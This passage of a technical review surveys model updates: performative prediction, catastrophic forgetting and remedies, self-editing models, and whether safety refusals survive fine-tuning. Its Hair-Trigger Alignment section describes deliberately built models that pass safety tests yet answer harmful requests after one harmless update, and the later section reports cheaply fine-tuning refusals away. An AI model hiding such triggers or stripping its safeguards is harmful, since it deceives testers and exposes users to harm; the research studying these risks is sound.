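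A stable model does not always have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and every 4 points added to the forecast add 1 point to the chance of heads. By their formulas, the stable model forecasts 76.7%, and the coin lands heads 76.7% of the time. But the model with the lowest squared error forecasts 90%, although the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. This exaggerated forecast has a lower error because it makes the outcome less uncertain and so easier to predict. Plain retraining ends at 76.7% in this example, while a method that accounted for the model's influence on the coin would lead to 90%.

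Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between the weights of the stable model and those of the best one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how fast the loss can change with the data. This is reassuring only if L is small. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best one. It also points to an example where retraining meets the condition for settling but settles on the model with the highest loss.

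Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation of credit scoring, using real records of 18,357 people. A simple classifier predicted who would default, and the simulated applicants responded by changing three of their ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little and failed to settle when they could change a lot. The theory's condition for settling was stricter than necessary. In a variant with one gradient step per round, no setting met it, but the runs with small responses still settled.

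The original theorem does not cover deep networks, because their losses are not strongly convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. This is more realistic because users see the predictions, and networks that make the same predictions affect users in the same way even if their weights differ. *When Predictions Shape Reality* reports that researchers have since shown retraining can reach a stable point for neural networks too. However, the procedure in the 2023 paper finds the weights with the lowest possible loss in every round, which gradient descent on a deep network is not guaranteed to do.

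Two further assumptions limit how far a developer can rely on the theory. The first is that the data always respond to the model in the same way, which leaves out the ordinary changes in the world that are the main reason for retraining. The second is that ε is known, but the developer usually doesn't know it. The developer can estimate ε by releasing different models and watching what users do, but by then the models have already influenced those users. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why a feedback loop settles or diverges than for showing in advance that a particular product will be stable.

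### Models that pass every test and fail after one update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proves that testing a model's outputs once, however thoroughly, can never by itself justify allowing small, harmless updates without retesting.

A forbidden pair consists of an input and a reply that the model must not give to it, such as a request for help with a bomb and a set of usable instructions. A model is statically aligned if it gives none of the forbidden replies. It is robust to a set of update data if it still gives none of them after one step of gradient descent on those data, whatever the step size. A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

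Under mild technical conditions, the theorem holds for every non-empty set of forbidden pairs and every non-empty set of update data, even when the data is harmless and unrelated to the forbidden pairs. Static alignment does not imply robustness, and no black-box test can certify robustness, even with unlimited questions.

The proof relies on the fact that two networks can give identical outputs and still learn differently. The network w₁w₂x from the discussion of regret is an example. In the first version, both weights are 1. In the second, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Both versions output x for every input, so nobody can tell them apart by querying them. Suppose each version is then trained for one step on the input 1 with the label 2, using a step size of 0.1. Both outputs are too low by 1, and the gradient for each weight is −1 times the other weight.

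| | Weights before | Output for x = 1 before | Weights after | Output for x = 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Second version | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.01 and 1.1 | 11.01 |

The first version moves a little towards the label, while the second goes far past it. Bakman and colleagues do the same with larger tables of weights. They write the last layer of a network as a product W₂W₁ and replace it with (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁), where A is a table of numbers and A⁻¹ is its inverse. A and A⁻¹ cancel out, so every output stays the same, but the gradients change. If there are at least two units between W₁ and W₂, they can choose A so that one step on the update data makes the network give a chosen forbidden output for a chosen input. In a two-page summary of their paper, they state that with h units, one update can produce up to h − 1 forbidden input-output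 pairs at once.

The technical conditions exclude cases in which the update could not have this effect. For example, the model must make some error on the update data, because otherwise the gradient is zero and the update changes nothing. The detailed proof covers a simpler setting than a chatbot, in which the output is a single number, the loss is the squared error, and the update changes only the last two layers. Bakman and colleagues say the argument extends to other losses, but they ran experiments to test whether real language models can hide failures in this way.

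They trained fragile versions of two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, with a two-part loss. One part rewarded good behaviour with the current weights, and the other rewarded bad behaviour with the weights the model would have after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. For the safety task, the bad behaviour was answering harmful requests. For honesty, it was giving false answers to trivia questions, and for privacy, it was revealing facts about invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten.

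The results for Llama are in percent. The three columns on the right give the fragile version's scores after a single step on different harmless data: the Alpaca examples used to build the fragile version, examples from the Dolly instruction collection, or school maths problems from GSM8K.

| Measure | Ordinary model, before and after Alpaca step | Fragile model, before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
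|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5 and 97.3 | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Correct trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 58.8 and 58.2 | 54.9 | 6.2 | 52.6 | 54.9 |
| Recall of "forgotten" facts | 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Before the update, a tester would have had little reason to prefer the ordinary model to the fragile one. After one step on harmless instructions, the fragile version answered most of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The fragile Mistral model's score on the same test fell from 94.8% to 4.4%. In the privacy experiment, the models kept most of their general knowledge after the step, so a developer who checked only for damage to useful abilities could have missed the failure.

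The hidden behaviour did not depend on the exact update the team had trained for. A different set of Alpaca examples had almost the same effect on Llama, as did step sizes up to ten times larger. Further harmless training also did not remove the behaviour quickly. After 200 steps on the original Alpaca examples, the fragile Llama still gave safe replies to only 18.5% of the AdvBench requests.

The maths problems look like an exception only at the smaller step size. The team also built a fragile Llama for steps ten times as large and had another language model rate its replies from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). One step on maths problems raised its average rating on AdvBench from 1.03 to 4.85. The method failed for steps ten times smaller than in the main experiment. Those models either behaved badly from the start or did not get noticeably worse after the update.

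In a separate experiment to measure how much a model can hide, the team added adapters of different sizes to the Llama model and trained it to produce random token sequences only after an update. The number of sequences it could hide rose roughly in proportion to the adapter's size. This fits the theorem but is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that larger models can hide more, because the base model was the same each time.

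Bakman and colleagues deliberately built their models to fail, so the experiments prove that such models can exist, but not that they are common. The paper acknowledges this and leaves open whether ordinary training ever produces them. Its results for ordinary models are mildly reassuring. The Llama model barely changed after any single step, although the Mistral model was less steady, and its share of safe replies on AdvBench fell from 85.2% to 78.6% after one step on maths problems. Longer fine-tuning can also weaken safety training in ordinary models, but the effect is more gradual than that of a hidden trigger.

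The fragile language models score slightly differently from the originals even before the update, so a sufficiently broad test might detect them. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds a fragile model can add any known test to its training data. This is convincing for public tests but less so for private ones. The practical danger is greatest when the builder and the tester are different people, for example when a company downloads an open model from a stranger, tests it and then trains it on its own data. A developer who trained the model from scratch has less reason to suspect hidden fragility but, according to the theorem, still cannot rule it out by asking the model questions.

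Under the theorem, a developer can still make the update and then test the new version. Someone with access to the weights can do this privately before any user sees the result. Such private testing isn't possible if the system learns directly from live interactions and uses the new weights immediately, because the update data don't exist until users supply them.

### What each kind of theory can and cannot show

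The four results answer different questions, and a guarantee from one does not fill the gaps in another.

| Theory | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set bound | The average error of one version on inputs like the test cases | The error after an update or a shift in the inputs |
| Regret bound | For convex losses, that average loss approaches that of the best fixed weights | That the loss is low, that any one decision is safe, or that a deep network will do as well |
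| Performative prediction | When repeated retraining settles down | That the settled model is good, or that a real product meets the condition |
| Hair-Trigger Alignment | That tests of outputs alone cannot guarantee behaviour after an update | How often ordinary models fail in this way |

Only the test-set bound applies to a deep network of any size without conditions on its loss, and it requires the network's weights to stay fixed. A developer who updates in batches can get a bound for each checkpoint by testing it on fresh cases before release. Cursor's Composer, which has a five-hour update cycle, could in principle have a new bound for every version, each used until the next version replaced it. A system whose weights change after every conversation has no version that lasts long enough to test. The case for such a system's safety has to rest on evidence of how networks behave when they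 are updated, because no known theorem guarantees that safety.

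## Experiments on forgetting and on ways to prevent it

To check whether a network keeps its old abilities after an update, researchers usually train it on one task, then another, and test it again on the first. They have found severe forgetting in such experiments since 1989. They have also developed several remedies, some of which work well in small language models over short sequences of tasks.

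### The first experiment

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They trained a small network on 17 addition facts involving the number one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got them all right, then trained it only on the 17 facts involving two. According to Robert French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five passes through the second set, and to 1% within ten. After 15 passes, the network got none of the old facts right. At first, the network got worse even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

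McCloskey and Cohen also compared a network with people. The network learned a list of word pairs, then a second list that paired the same first words with new ones. In an older study of this task, people still remembered about half of the first list after learning the second, but the network soon got none of it right.

A network of this kind can learn both sets of sums when trained on them mixed together, so the forgetting came from learning them one after the other, not from too little capacity.

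### Why shared weights cause forgetting

A network with a single weight, w, shows how forgetting happens. Suppose task A has the loss ½(w − 1)² and task B has the loss ½(w − 3)². Training on A ends at w = 1. The gradient of B's loss there is w − 3 = −2, so with a step size of 0.1, the first step on B moves w to 1.2 and raises A's loss only to 0.02. But B's loss contains no information about A, so training continues to w = 3, where B's loss is zero and A's is 2.

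In a network with many weights, one small step on B changes A's loss by approximately

−η (g_A · g_B)

Here η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. Training on B also helps with A if this sum is positive, and makes A worse if it is negative. Once the network has fully learned A, g_A is zero, so the first steps on B raise A's loss only slightly. The damage then depends on how sharply A's loss curves in the direction that training on B moves the weights.

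Forgetting is often avoidable, because a large network usually has many settings of its weights that work for both the old task and the new one. Suppose task A requires w₁ = 1 and task B requires w₁ + w₂ = 3. Setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 solves both. But if training on B starts from w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, gradient descent raises both weights equally and ends at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, which solves B but no longer solves A. The remedies below are ways of steering training towards weights that work for both tasks.

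### Replaying old data

Replay mixes stored examples from old tasks into the training data for the new one. In the two-weight example, any share of old examples, however small, eventually leads to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. With a single weight, the tasks conflict, and the compromise depends on the share of old examples. Equal shares of A and B give w = 2, where the loss on each task is ½. If only a tenth of the examples come from A, w = 2.8, which is nearly ideal for B but poor for A.

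A system that learns for a long time cannot store everything, so it has to choose which examples to keep. One simple method is reservoir sampling. If the store holds 1,000 examples, the 50,000th example to arrive has a 2% chance (1,000/50,000) of replacing a random stored one. Every example so far then has the same chance of being in the store, and the method needs no signal that one task has ended and another has begun. According to *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026), Chaudhry and colleagues combined replay with reservoir sampling and clearly outperformed earlier methods in settings without such signals.

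The same idea works for stored memory. *ESCROW* (2026) tested an agent for company workflows that changes its stored material in response to feedback from production. The experiment replayed four successive 15-day periods of 210 cases each. One version of the system kept the cases it had already solved and checked each revision against them, while the other discarded them. Over the four rounds, success on past problems fell from 0.857 to 0.7 without the old cases but stayed near 0.84 with them. Keeping the old cases did not noticeably slow the learning of new ones.

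Replay is probably the most dependable remedy, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a model has to rehearse ever more data as it gains experience. Language models also go through several rounds of training, each with its own data to preserve. A company whose service learns from its users must keep their data for replay or find a substitute for it. Some old data should also be forgotten, as shown by the language models that Li and colleagues updated with outdated PyTorch documentation.

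### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation needs no old examples once the first task is over. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). After task A, the system saves the weights and estimates how much each one matters to A. It then trains on task B with the loss

L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w*_i)²

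L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, w_i is the current value of weight i, and w*_i is its value at the end of task A. F_i measures how important that weight is to task A, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and Σ adds up the penalties for all the weights. The penalty for changing a weight increases with its importance, so weights that hardly affected task A can change almost freely.

F_i, the weight's Fisher information, is large if a small change in the weight would change the network's answers a lot. To estimate it, the system runs the network on examples from A, measures the slope of the log-probability of its answers with respect to that weight, and averages the square of this slope over the examples.

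In the single-weight example, F and λ can both be 1, so the penalty is ½(w − 1)². Training on B now minimises

½(w − 3)² + ½(w − 1)²

The gradient is 2w − 4, which is zero at w = 2. This is the joint optimum, which equal replay also reaches, but this method reaches it without storing any examples from A. The method is exact here because the penalty is identical to A's loss.

In a deep network, the penalty only approximates the old loss. It treats the loss as a bowl centred on the old weights and assumes that each weight affects the loss independently of the others. Neither assumption holds for the small network from the discussion of regret, which outputs w₁w₂x. Suppose task A requires an output of 1 for x = 1, and training on A ended with both weights at 1. Each weight then has an importance of 1.

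| Weights after further training | True loss on task A | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

The penalty discourages the harmless change in the second row more than the harmful one in the third. Both errors tend to grow as the weights move away from the values at which the system measured their importance. A developer can raise λ to prevent more forgetting, but this also blocks more harmless changes that the new task might need.

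The penalties also accumulate. Suppose a third task has the loss ½(w − 5)². The combined penalty for A and B is centred on 2 and is twice as strong as the penalty for one task, so training ends at w = 3. With 99 old tasks of equal weight, training on the next task moves w only 1/100 of the way to that task's best value. This is correct if all the tasks still matter, but if the world has changed, the penalties keep the model fitted to conditions that no longer exist.

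Someone also has to decide when a task has ended, so that the system can save the weights and measure their importance. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* notes that the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, like other classic methods, was designed mainly for tasks with known boundaries, but that real changes are often unpredictable. User feedback usually arrives as a mixture of topics with no boundaries between them.

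### Giving new knowledge its own weights

If a network has one weight for task A and another for task B, it can do both perfectly as long as it uses the right weight for each. Developers can do something similar by training one adapter for each task and switching between them. But a single adapter that is active for every request can still change old answers, even though the original weights stay frozen.

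Lin and colleagues tried to separate new knowledge more finely by replacing part of one layer in a language model of 1.3 billion weights with a memory of one million slots. For each token, the model looks up the 32 slots that best match its input, four times in parallel, so each lookup uses a tiny part of the memory. When new text arrives, training changes 500 slots for a short fact, or 10,000 for a longer passage, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

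The choice of slots is the important step. Some slots help with grammar or general knowledge in almost every text, so changing them would cause widespread damage. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. It borrows a formula from document search, where the same calculation identifies a document's distinctive words:

score = (share of lookups in the new batch that go to this slot) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

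N is the number of background batches of ordinary text, 1,000 in this study, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. For example, a slot that receives 0.5% of the new lookups but appears in 900 background batches would score 0.005 × log(1,001/901), or about 0.0005. A slot that receives 0.2% of the new lookups but appears in only 3 background batches would score 0.002 × log(1,001/4), or about 0.011. The method ranks the second slot higher, even though the new text uses it less.

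In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. Each training batch consisted of paraphrases of a single fact, as might happen if a system learned immediately from one user's correction. The model's score on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions used to measure forgetting, fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, by 71% with a low-rank adapter, and by 11% with sparse updates. Sparse updates taught the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

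A second test used 1,824 Wikipedia passages, again one at a time. All three methods learned the material about equally well, but the sparse method again forgot much less.

The comparison favours the sparse method because its model started with better factual knowledge and because Lin and colleagues gave each method the optimiser, or rule for taking training steps, that suited it best. When they trained all the weights with the simpler optimiser that the sparse method used, the model forgot less but also learned less. Settings that raised the score on the new facts from 0.36 to 0.56 cut the score on Natural Questions from 0.14 to 0.05. The sparse method scored above 0.7 on the new facts, so a difference in optimisers does not explain its advantage.

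Lin and colleagues trained their model with memory slots from the beginning, which a company with a finished model cannot do. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds memory layers to pretrained models, and also reports fast learning with minimal forgetting. But both studies deal mainly with new facts, which a system can often look up in documents. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say they still have to test their method on harder tasks such as coding, where looking things up helps less.

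### Learning from the model's own outputs

The source of the training data also affects forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers written by someone else, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning does.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. The reward depended only on whether the attempt succeeded, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They measured forgetting in the language models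 with six general benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and programming.

Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new tasks while scores on the old ones stayed almost the same. Supervised fine-tuning achieved similar gains only with a loss of old abilities. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small improvement from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in scores on the old tasks.

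The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's answers, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. To study this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The network output a digit, and any digit with the same parity as the image counted as correct. The old task was recognising clothing, which the network had also learned.

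Suppose that for a picture of an even number, the original network says "4" with a probability of 40%, "8" with 10%, and an odd digit with 50%. Two retrained networks could both be right 98% of the time:

| Network | Says "4" | Says "8" | Says an odd digit | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| Keeps the old preference | 78.4% | 19.6% | 2% | 1.27 |
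| Learns to say "8" | 1% | 97% | 2% | 2.86 |

Labelling every even picture "8" pushes the network towards the last row. Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "8" equally, so it does little to move the network away from "4", which it already outputs more often. In the real experiment, divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the team used. It explained 71% in the language models, where the measurements were noisier.

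Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because of the answers the model learns, not because of the method itself. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the small network's original answers, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also considered Lai and colleagues' explanation, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it makes bad answers less likely. But a model trained only on its own successful answers also stayed close to the original, which suggests that training on its own answers matters more.

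Forgetting depends on which weights an update changes, as well as how many. This helps to reconcile the results on sparse memory with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the number of weights changed does not reliably predict forgetting. When Lin and colleagues updated the same number of slots but chose the ones the new text used most, without considering ordinary text, the model forgot more.

The results suggest that some feedback signals are safer than others for a system that learns from users. Ratings and kept edits apply to answers the model itself produced, so the system can use them for reinforcement learning. Text rewritten by a user is easier to learn from but may be very different from anything the model would have written. However, the rewards in these experiments all reflected real success, and each model learned only one new task. A long series of small changes could still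 move a model far from its starting point.

### Nested Learning and the sleep framework

Transformer compares a language model to a brain without a hippocampus, the region that stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate from one another. The neocortex learns more slowly. Researchers at Google have tried to build a similar division into language models.

*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 7 November 2025) treats a model as a set of learning problems nested inside one another. In the accompanying paper, *Nested Learning* (2025), each part has its own flow of gradients. The team's Hope architecture adds a chain of blocks that change more slowly than the context but, unlike ordinary weights, still update during use. One block might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, so new information reaches the slower blocks gradually.

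In *Language Models Need Sleep*, the team (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) says that using different speeds postpones forgetting but is not enough, because new knowledge still competes with old knowledge for the same weights. It proposes a two-stage sleep framework, which Google Research (2026) presented in a post on 27 October 2026.

The first stage, consolidation, takes place just before a fast block updates and would lose some of its contents:

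1. The system calculates the fast block's new weights but does not use them yet.
2. It adds a small set of fresh weights to the next, slower block.
3. It trains only those fresh weights, so that the model with the updated fast block behaves like the model before the update. The training text comes from the model itself.
4. It then switches to the new weights and clears the fast block's temporary additions, so that it can use the space again.

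In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about what it has recently learned, sometimes drawing on unrelated parts of its knowledge. The system selects the texts that seem most useful, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for writing the texts that improved their copies.

In the most relevant test, models learned one after the other to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their training. A model that relied only on its context lost most of what it had learned, and ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged performance on at least one language. Hope with three levels of consolidation nearly matched the scores it had reached when it learned each language alone. Hope with consolidation also beat elastic weight consolidation in three tests of sorting texts into a growing list of categories.

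Another test measured how well a model could answer questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see:

| Method | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, full version | 48.9% | 46.2% |
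| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on texts the model wrote itself, which SEAL already did. The new parts of the sleep framework add 2 to 3 points. This test measures how much a model learned from the passages, not how much it forgot about other subjects, so the evidence on forgetting comes mainly from the experiments with the two languages and the text categories.

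A model that learns from text it wrote itself also risks model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes forgetting, in which a new task interferes with an old one, from model collapse, in which a model gets worse because it repeatedly trains on generated data. A model that sleeps often could suffer from both. The selection and rewards in the dreaming stage should help, but experiments on two languages and a few hundred passages are too small to show whether they are enough over many cycles.

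Behrouz and colleagues suggest including the fresh weights in the model from the start and switching them on when needed. A fast block can pass its knowledge on and free the space, but the slowest block cannot, so the reserve would eventually run out unless the system merged or deleted old additions. According to Search Engine Journal, Google has not reported how much computing a sleep cycle requires, and nobody outside the team has replicated the results. The article also notes that a false fact is easy to correct before consolidation but hard to remove from the weights afterwards.

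### Models that edit their own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the self-editing experiment that The Rio Times reported. A 27-billion-weight model from the Qwen3.5 family receives its marked answers to practice problems, along with a programming session in which it can read and change its own weights. It can run the original and edited versions on the same problems up to 20 times. In the version of the experiment with the largest gains, the software also tests the final edit on 256 hidden practice problems before the model decides whether to submit it.

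The best edit raised one setting, which affects how quickly information fades within the network, by the same amount in 48 layers. The original model often found the right result but then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. After the edit, fewer answers reached that limit, so the gain in accuracy seems to come largely from finishing more answers rather than from learning new mathematics.

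Fan and colleagues also overwrote eight rows of one table of weights in a copy of the model with random numbers, which reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the table and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33%. The undamaged model used only text problems to find this repair, but the repair also raised the copy's average score on six image tests from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

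Among the smaller models, the 2-billion-weight version made no edit. The 4-billion version made edits that left it unable to solve any test problem, then withdrew them. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The comparison included only one or two sessions per size, so it is weak evidence that the ability depends on size.

The preprint describes accuracy as rising over eight sessions, but this is not continual learning in the usual sense, because the edits did not build on one another. The main test used mathematics problems like those the model had practised on, so it measured improvement at one task, while an edit to 48 layers can affect every other task. Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate each new version for safety as well as performance and approve it before use.

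In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), the edited model also writes the next edit. The system merges an edit only if it improves results on problems the model never sees. Gains can then accumulate over successive edits, but so can losses that those problems do not measure.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a long time can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to distinguish between two categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each category had 600 training images and 100 test images. The network then moved on to a new pair of categories, and continued in this way for thousands of tasks.

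The team measured accuracy on each new pair, so forgetting did not affect the score. With one choice of settings, the network reached 89% on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear model. The later tasks were no harder on average, so the network had become worse at learning them.

One cause is that some units stop responding. A common kind of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training pushes its input below zero for every example, its gradient is also zero, so gradient descent can no longer change it. Dohare and colleagues found that many units stopped responding this way, weights grew large, and the remaining units became less varied.

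Continual backpropagation regularly resets a very small share of a network's least useful units to random values. Networks trained this way kept learning well throughout the experiments. However, a unit that seems useless now may hold knowledge that the model will need later. Elastic weight consolidation protects old knowledge by making weights harder to change, which can make new learning harder. A system meant to run for years needs to keep old abilities and stay able to learn, and a method that does well on one can do badly on the other.

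Dohare and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and used far smaller networks than today's language models, so we cannot predict from their results when a language model would start to lose plasticity. But the results do show that the problem can take hundreds of tasks to appear. If the fall from 89% to 77% were spread evenly over 2,000 tasks, the fall over ten tasks would be only 0.06 percentage points, which most experiments would miss.

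### What short experiments leave untested

Most of the evidence on language models comes from much shorter sequences.

| Experiment | What arrives in sequence | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | A new skill | 1 task |
| Behrouz and colleagues | Unfamiliar languages | 2 languages |
| Lin and colleagues | Facts or passages | 1,000 facts or 1,824 passages |
| *ESCROW* (stored memory) | Cases from a working service | 4 periods of 15 days |
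| Dohare and colleagues (image networks) | Pairs of image categories | 2,000 tasks |

A product can exceed these numbers quickly. Cursor's five-hour cycle would produce about 430 updates in three months. If each update removed 0.1% of some old ability and the losses compounded, about 35% of that ability would be gone by the end. Such a small loss is hard to detect after a single update, because measuring accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.8 million test cases by the formula for a fixed model. Testing two versions on the same questions takes fewer, but developers should also compare each version with the original to detect small losses that have added up.

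Tests also need to cover more than the tasks the model is learning. A model that adapts to one person's emails may get better at those emails while its answers on other subjects get worse. Repeating a fixed set of varied questions after every update can reveal this, but only for the abilities that someone thought to include. The general tests in these studies mostly don't check whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

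Changes in real use are also less orderly than a sequence of separate tasks. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for systems that detect faulty products in factories, trains models on one type of component or dataset after another. It finds that results depend on the structure of this sequence as well as on the detector's design. *InCLAD* acknowledges that it omits changes in inspection equipment, quality standards and the meaning of labels over time. If a factory tightens its definition of a scratch, for example, some old labels become wrong, and a model that remembers them perfectly will make mistakes.

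Finally, the data in these experiments do not depend on how the model behaves. *ESCROW* uses cases from a real service, but both versions of the agent received the same ones, whatever they had learned before, which makes the comparison fair. In live use, a model that handles one kind of request badly may stop receiving it, because people take those requests elsewhere. The model then gets less feedback on the ability it is losing.

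## Experiments on whether safety training survives later updates

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by changing its weights, so later training that changes them again can undo this behavior. To measure how much survives, researchers take a model that passes a set of safety tests, fine-tune it on unrelated data and repeat the tests.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two harmless instruction datasets. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits, and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies rated 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for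 Llama. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. The models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other requests, and higher learning rates generally weakened safety more.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that learning to be helpful works against learning to refuse. Removing the refusals deliberately is far cheaper, since fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it answer almost any harmful request.

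Later experiments confirm that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, but the size of the effect varies widely. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, found that a model answered 66.0% of harmful requests after training on school maths problems and 6.2% after training on film reviews. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. A single training step usually has little effect, as with the ordinary Llama model in the *Hair-Trigger Alignment* experiments.

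### Replaying refusals with the new data

Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, with safety as the old task and the user's data as the new one. They imagine a company that customises a model on data its users upload. They first trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that only looked suspicious. They then trained low-rank adapters on the user's data, which was either 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative, or 10,000 programming tasks. In a second version of the experiment, 10% of the user's data was harmful requests with harmful answers.

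The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over three public test sets. The numbers in each cell are for maths, reviews and code.

| Method | How it protects the safety training | Clean data | 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0, 6.2, 46.4 | 76.7, 78.3, 86.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to important weights | 44.8, 1.6, 8.7 | Not tested |
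| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from both rounds of training | 16.0, 2.2, 9.3 | Not tested |
| Learning without Forgetting | Keeps the network's internal activity on the new data close to the safe model's | 2.7, 2.1, 4.3 | 2.7, 2.1, 4.3 |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that would raise the loss on stored safety examples | 0.9, 1.6, 0.4 | 16.6, 15.0, 6.8 |
| Refresh Learning | Replays safety examples and partly unlearns before each step | 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 | Not tested |
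| Dark experience replay | Replays safety examples with the safe model's original scores | 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 | 2.3, 5.9, 1.7 |
| Lisa | Alternates between safety data and user data and limits the drift | Not in this comparison | 1.8, 6.6, 1.2 |

Dark experience replay goes one step beyond ordinary replay. For each stored request, the system also saves the scores that the safe model gave to every possible next token, before the software turned them into probabilities. Training then minimises

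L_user + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

L_user is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. For a stored request x, z is the list of saved scores and f(x) is the current model's list. The double bars mean squaring the differences between the two lists and adding them up, and λ sets how much the safety examples count.

Suppose the safe model could begin its reply to a harmful request only with "Sorry", which had a score of 4, or "Sure", which had a score of 1. It would begin with "Sorry" 95% of the time. If maths training moves the scores to 3 and 2, that probability falls to 73%, and the penalty is (3 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. Training can remove the penalty only by restoring both scores. Ordinary replay would treat "Sorry" as the right answer and keep raising its probability past 95%. The saved scores therefore preserve how likely the model was to refuse, as well as the fact that it refused. The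 storage they need is manageable. For 250 refusals of 200 tokens each and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they take up about 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes per score.

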